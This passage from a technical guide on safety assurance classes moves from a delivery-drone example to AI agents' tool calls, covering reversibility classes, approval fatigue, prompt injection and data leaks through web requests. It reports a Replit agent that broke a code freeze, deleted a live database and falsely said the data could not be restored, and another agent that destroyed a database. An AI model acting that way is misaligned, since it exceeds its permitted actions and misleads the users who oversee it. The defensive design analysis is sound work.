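| 1 | Tests of normal operation and of the plausibility checks |
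| 2 | Enough sensing trials for the limit with recovery credit, and tests of the recovery in the worst conditions |
| 3 | Enough sensing trials for the limit without credit, analysis of the requirements and design, and trials with real users |
| 4 | As for class 3, plus analysis of the code, a proof or complete test of the logic that triggers the action, and an outside review |

Class 2 isn't necessarily cheaper than class 3. The camera needs fewer trials, but the monitor and the recovery need their own evidence.

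### What to monitor in service

The evidence depends on assumptions about how people will use the drone, and those assumptions can stop being true. EASA's 2024 guidance requires developers to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking their design assumptions, and to decide which data to record. The drone's figures are again illustrative.

| Assumption | Value used | What to record |
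|---|---|---|
| Demand rate | 1 emergency landing in 1,000 flight hours | Every emergency landing and its cause |
| Occupied spots | 1 in 10 | Pictures of each chosen spot |
| Recovery success (D3) | 9 in 10, within 5.5 seconds | Every diversion, its timing and its result |
| Human response (D2) | Assessment takes at most 18 seconds | Time from alarm to command, including practice alarms |
| Operating conditions | Weather limits and charge reserve | Weather along the route, and charge on landing |

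If emergency landings happen twice as often as assumed, D3 causes twice as much harm, and the limit on the camera's miss rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. But the monthly count also varies by chance. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a month should average 10 emergency landings. If the operator investigates whenever a month has 16 or more, chance alone will cause an investigation about one month in 20. If the true rate has doubled, the count will reach 16 in the first month about 84% of the time.

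Recovery success is much harder to check this way. Only one of those 10 emergency landings a month involves an occupied spot, and the camera misses 1 in 100 occupied spots. The fleet would therefore really test the recovery only about once every eight years, and each failure could injure someone. A first year without accidents is no evidence that the recovery works.

The operator can learn faster by running the D3 camera and its monitor during ordinary deliveries without acting on their outputs. Each disagreement between them is worth investigating, and a person can check a sample of the cases where they agree. The *Co-Pilot* post describes similar "shadow operations" in EASA's 2026 proposal as a way to gather service experience. But most deliveries end in familiar gardens, so the operator still needs tests over markets and car parks.

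Some warnings don't appear in the drone's own data. EASA also asks organisations to give suppliers, users and others a way to report risks. A resident who has seen drones come down near a playground may know about a problem before the operator does.

### When to reopen a class

The developer should review a decision's class when a monitored value crosses its threshold and after any accident or near miss. The developer should also review it before any change to the drone or its use takes effect. The last of the Joint Services' 13 tasks is to assess every proposed change for new hazards and new causes of existing ones, then update the safety documents.

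| Change | Decision to review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator flies in worse weather | D1 | A bad reroute could now end in an emergency landing |
| One pilot supervises more drones | D2 | Alarms may have to wait |
| The monitor switches to the main camera | D3 | The recovery is no longer independent |
| An update changes the height estimate | D4 and any other decision that uses height | A wrong height could trigger a motor shutdown |

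A developer who reviewed only the software that makes the decision could easily miss the last two changes. Amazon's drones fell after an update to their sensing, and removing the squat switches might have looked like just a way to save weight.

Raising a class should take much less evidence than lowering one. If the operator has good reason to doubt D3's monitor, D3 should lose its recovery credit and move to class 3 at once. The camera then has to meet the 1-in-1,000 limit. If the developer has only the original 300 trials, then until there is new evidence the drone should fly only where an emergency landing is unlikely to endanger anyone. Returning D3 to class 2 would take new tests of the monitor and a check by someone outside the development team.

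Retraining the camera's network also makes the old trials much weaker evidence, because they tested a different network. The developer needs another 300 trials for the new version, preferably at new places. If the developer keeps adjusting the network until it passes at the same 300 places, the network may learn those places and do no better elsewhere. Once the new version passes, the operator can install it on a few drones first, so that a fault the trials missed doesn't reach the whole fleet on the same day.

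## Apply the method to software agents

An AI agent built on a language model can edit files, send messages and spend money. It does this by calling tools, which are functions that other programs provide, and each call is a decision in the sense used so far. Few of these decisions can injure anyone. The usual harms are lost work, lost money and leaked confidential information.

### The class depends on the arguments

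A tool's effect depends on its arguments, the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool. A database tool can count the rows in a table or delete the table, and a payment tool can send $5 or $50,000. Rating a tool by its name therefore puts actions with different consequences in the same class, as rating a whole machine does.

Waghmare and Sufi first assign each tool to the class of its broadest effect, then lower the class for certain narrowly defined arguments. A call with missing or unrecognised arguments keeps the higher class. They define each exception by what the call must contain, not by the absence of words like "delete". A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, may still run a function that changes data. Dangerous options are also easy to overlook. The AI that helped with their review rated a tool for searching web pages as harmless, but it can write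 its results to a file.

An action's class also depends on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page can send data out, because an agent that has seen a private file can put its contents into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" therefore treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

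### Reading a tool's result is sensing

An agent learns about the world from the text its tools return, and it can misread that text. An empty search result may mean that a folder contains nothing, that the agent lacks permission to see the files, or that the search failed. An agent that lacks permission to see the files may conclude that the folder is empty and delete it.

As with the drone, the engineer can work backwards from the decision. Before an agent deletes a database, it has to be right about which database it is connected to, whether a backup exists and whether anyone is using the data. Ordinary software can check all three directly. These checks are a better safeguard than a second language model reading the same text, because an ambiguous result may mislead both models.

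Unlike a barometer reading, a tool result may also be deliberately deceptive. A web page or an email can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Error rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to this danger, because an attacker looks for inputs that fool the agent.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how freely an agent may act in each. The last column shows how many of the 536 tools in their registry fall into each class. The tools are on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

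| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1 Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2 Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
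| R4 Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

R1 means restoration in the strict sense described earlier, so a log that contains the old state is not enough if the agent can't write that state back. A message meant for outsiders is always in R4, even if the sender can delete it.

Most of the tools only read, but 57% of the 203 that change something are in R4. These labels are drafts, and a review by Sufi casts doubt on many of them. He examined 150 tools and rated 148, matching the registry on 75, rating 67 higher and rating 6 lower. He agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. R1 therefore deserves the most distrust, particularly because it lets an agent change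 things without asking.

The review doesn't establish the right labels either. Sufi is a coauthor, and he approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim independent agreement on the ratings.

Suppliers can also attach their own labels to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools and got a different class from the registry's for 118. The supplier's label was stricter for 85 of these and looser for 33. Ten tools in the registry's R4 class had a read-only label. Some mismatch was inevitable because the suppliers' labels cannot express compensation.

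Waghmare and Sufi tested whether sorting actions by reversibility reduces the number of approval prompts by applying their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session guard would have prompted for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. The counts are probably similar because so few changes qualify as R1 that nearly all changes still need a prompt.

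The guard did better against attacks. It would have asked the user about the harmful action in all 29 cases that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. But all 11 extra cases depended on treating web reads as possible leaks. The recordings came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and can't show whether the user would have refused.

### Undoing an edit can destroy other work

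Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery itself, comparing three ways to undo an agent's edit.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
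| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

The same thing can happen in a database. Suppose an agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its action by deleting the table. The database looks as it did at the start, so a test that compares only the two states would pass, but the colleague's row is gone. A developer who claims that a recovery works should show both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

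Recovery can also depend on software that the agent doesn't control. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich text editor was lost in all three.

These tests used made-up files and one change at a time, so they don't cover two people writing at once. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery works in everyday use. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules.

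### Whether reversibility can stand in for severity

Waghmare and Sufi don't use reversibility as a replacement for severity. Other schemes from 2026 combine the two in different ways.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes of action and call reversibility the organising variable.

| Classes | Actions | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
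| A1, A2 | Read, analyse | Nothing to reverse |
| A3, A4 | Draft, recommend | Full |
| A5, A6 | Write internal notes, commit internal changes | Full for notes, partial for commits |
| A7 | Contact a customer or publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | Partial |
| A9, A10 | Move funds, file with a regulator | None |
| A11, A12 | Change access or infrastructure, create other agents | None for access changes, and both amplify risk |

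The order depends on more than reversibility, since A8 is easier to reverse than A7. A12 comes last because an agent that can create other agents can extend its own reach. Hsu and colleagues record effects on customers and markets separately, along with data sensitivity. They also assess combined actions, so that a dangerous decision doesn't look harmless because someone has divided it into steps. For example, if one agent retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move funds even though no single agent can.

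Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) want to insure agents, so in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* they give each action an irreversibility weight from 0 to 1.

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Write to a file with a version history | 0.10 |
| Insert into a database that can roll back | 0.20 |
| Delete, with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email | 0.80 |
| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
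| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

They multiply this weight by a combined score for how widely the effects spread, how uncertain the action is, when it occurs and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent. They then use the value at risk to convert the result into dollars. In their example, an agent changes a live customer database without a trial run. They estimate a 22.1% chance of failure and a possible loss of $29,200, which gives an expected loss of about $6,450.

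Reading has a weight of zero, and because the weight is a multiplier, reading always scores zero, however confidential the data. Waghmare and Sufi's guard is more cautious about reads, since a read can be the first step of a leak. The weights are also judgements, and there is no evidence that an email is 80% as irreversible as a permanent deletion. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, the score ranked risk only modestly well, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

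*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions, including reversibility. A single high score puts the entire agent in the top tier. This prevents a serious risk from being hidden by an average, but it puts an agent that can only send birthday greetings to customers in the same tier as one that runs a bank's payments.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, rate reversibility and impact separately. Their approval gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Of these approaches, this one comes closest to the four-class rule and seems the best. A message about lunch can't be taken back once someone has read it, but it does no harm. A wrong figure in a payroll file is easy to correct, but it does serious harm if the payments go out first.

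### Severe actions that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that backups and detection cannot make up for a missing preventive control when an action is both severe and irreversible. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of tasks. If a catastrophe costs at least θ and occurs in a share *p* of tasks, where *p* is at most 1%, then

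average loss in the worst 1% ≥ θ × *p* ÷ 0.01

In their invented example, θ is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59%, so the average is at least $29,700. The firm tolerates only $2,500. Faster alarms and better backups would reduce its other losses but not this one. The firm has to prevent the action, for instance by withholding the permission or sending the action through a separate system with its own authorisation.

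The proof assumes that review cannot stop the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share *q* of catastrophic actions, the minimum falls to 1 − *q* times its original value. An approval prompt comes before the action, so *q* could be high, depending on how carefully people read the prompts.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe.

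A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and its block rate stayed flat over the session.

Nagaraj and Lee's minimum falls from $29,700 to only about $25,700 if *q* is the testers' rate, and to about $3,300 if *q* is the classifier's rate. Even the lower figure is more than the firm tolerates. Anthropic published its data to justify making automatic review the default, and the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar commands. Even so, a developer should not claim much recovery credit for a prompt without measuring what users catch.

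Similarly, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub's Copilot agent became 9.1 percentage points more likely to approve it. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards most of them. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although the agents may all have improved.

Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed software practitioners, suggests showing in the prompt whether the user can undo the action.

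Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its reviewers actually do. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the agent no longer qualifies for the tier in which a person approves each important action. They suggest measuring attention by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and counting how many reviewers catch it.

Asking less often would also help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the guard issued prompts for about 22% of calls in ordinary runs. For an agent that makes 200 calls a day, prompting only for calls that appear irreversible would mean about 2 prompts a day instead of 43, few enough that someone might well read them carefully.

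The 0.8% figure may be too low for other uses. All the calls came from Anthropic's customers, and nearly half were for software engineering. Claude itself classified the calls. Anthropic also looked at each call separately, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

New users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing approval with a veto, which works only if they have time to use it. Xu and colleagues cite an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent destroyed a live database in nine seconds.

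### The agent's report is advice

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did, and the user decides what to do next. The report is therefore an advisory function, and an omission in it is like a missed alert.

Suppose an agent has to check a year of invoices but can't open the file for March. If it reports only that it found no errors, the user has no reason to look at March. The user could tell the agent to mention every obstacle, but that wouldn't be an independent check, because the agent would still write the report. Ordinary software could use the log to list every failed call and unopened file, and attach the list to the report.

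A false report can also prevent a recovery that would have worked. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes during a code freeze, but it deleted his live database and then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back.

The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which is the kind of prevention Nagaraj and Lee recommend. An agent's claim about whether something is recoverable should have the same assurance class as the decision that depends on it, unless the user checks the claim.

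### Five actions of an office agent

A hypothetical office agent shows how to assign the classes. The office treats a loss of up to $1,000 as slight, a much lower limit than the military scale's, and any leak of confidential information as serious.

| Action | Reversibility | Assurance class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a folder of contracts | R0 | 3 | The manager may not notice that the summary leaves out a deadline |
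| Edit the shared budget | R2 | 2 | Staff can correct the file, and a separate program checks the totals before anyone uses them |
| Delete a former client's records | R3 | 3 | An administrator can restore them for 30 days, but nobody may notice in time |
| Pay a supplier | R4 | 1 up to $1,000 a day in total, otherwise 4 | The money may never come back |
| Email a customer | R4 | 4 | Nobody can take back what the customer has read |

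The summary has the lowest reversibility class but not the lowest assurance class. The agent changes nothing by reading the contracts, but the manager may rely on the summary to decide whether to renew one. If the manager also reads the contracts in full, the summary can move to class 1.

The budget belongs in class 2 only if tests show that the separate program and the correction work, including when a colleague has since edited the file. The office could remove the agent's permission to delete the client's records and let it only move them to an archive. An administrator could then delete them after checking with the people who use them.

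The payment limit has to apply to the daily total. If it applied only to each payment, the agent could make 40 payments of $500 and lose $20,000 in a day. Even with a daily limit, the agent could lose about that much over 20 working days, so somebody also needs to check the bank statement every week.

The office can make emails safer by holding each one in the outbox for 10 minutes. If a separate program needs at most 2 minutes to check the recipient and attachments and stop a bad message, at least 8 minutes remain. The agent's decision to send can then move to class 2, provided tests show that the program catches the errors that matter. Releasing the message from the outbox stays in class 4, like the last 5.5 seconds of the drone's descent.

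Safin and Balta make a similar distinction between pending entries, which people can still change, and final submissions, which are hard to undo. The agent could prepare large payments and unusual emails as pending entries for a person to release. That person would see a few requests a day, each with the amount or the full message, instead of dozens of commands.
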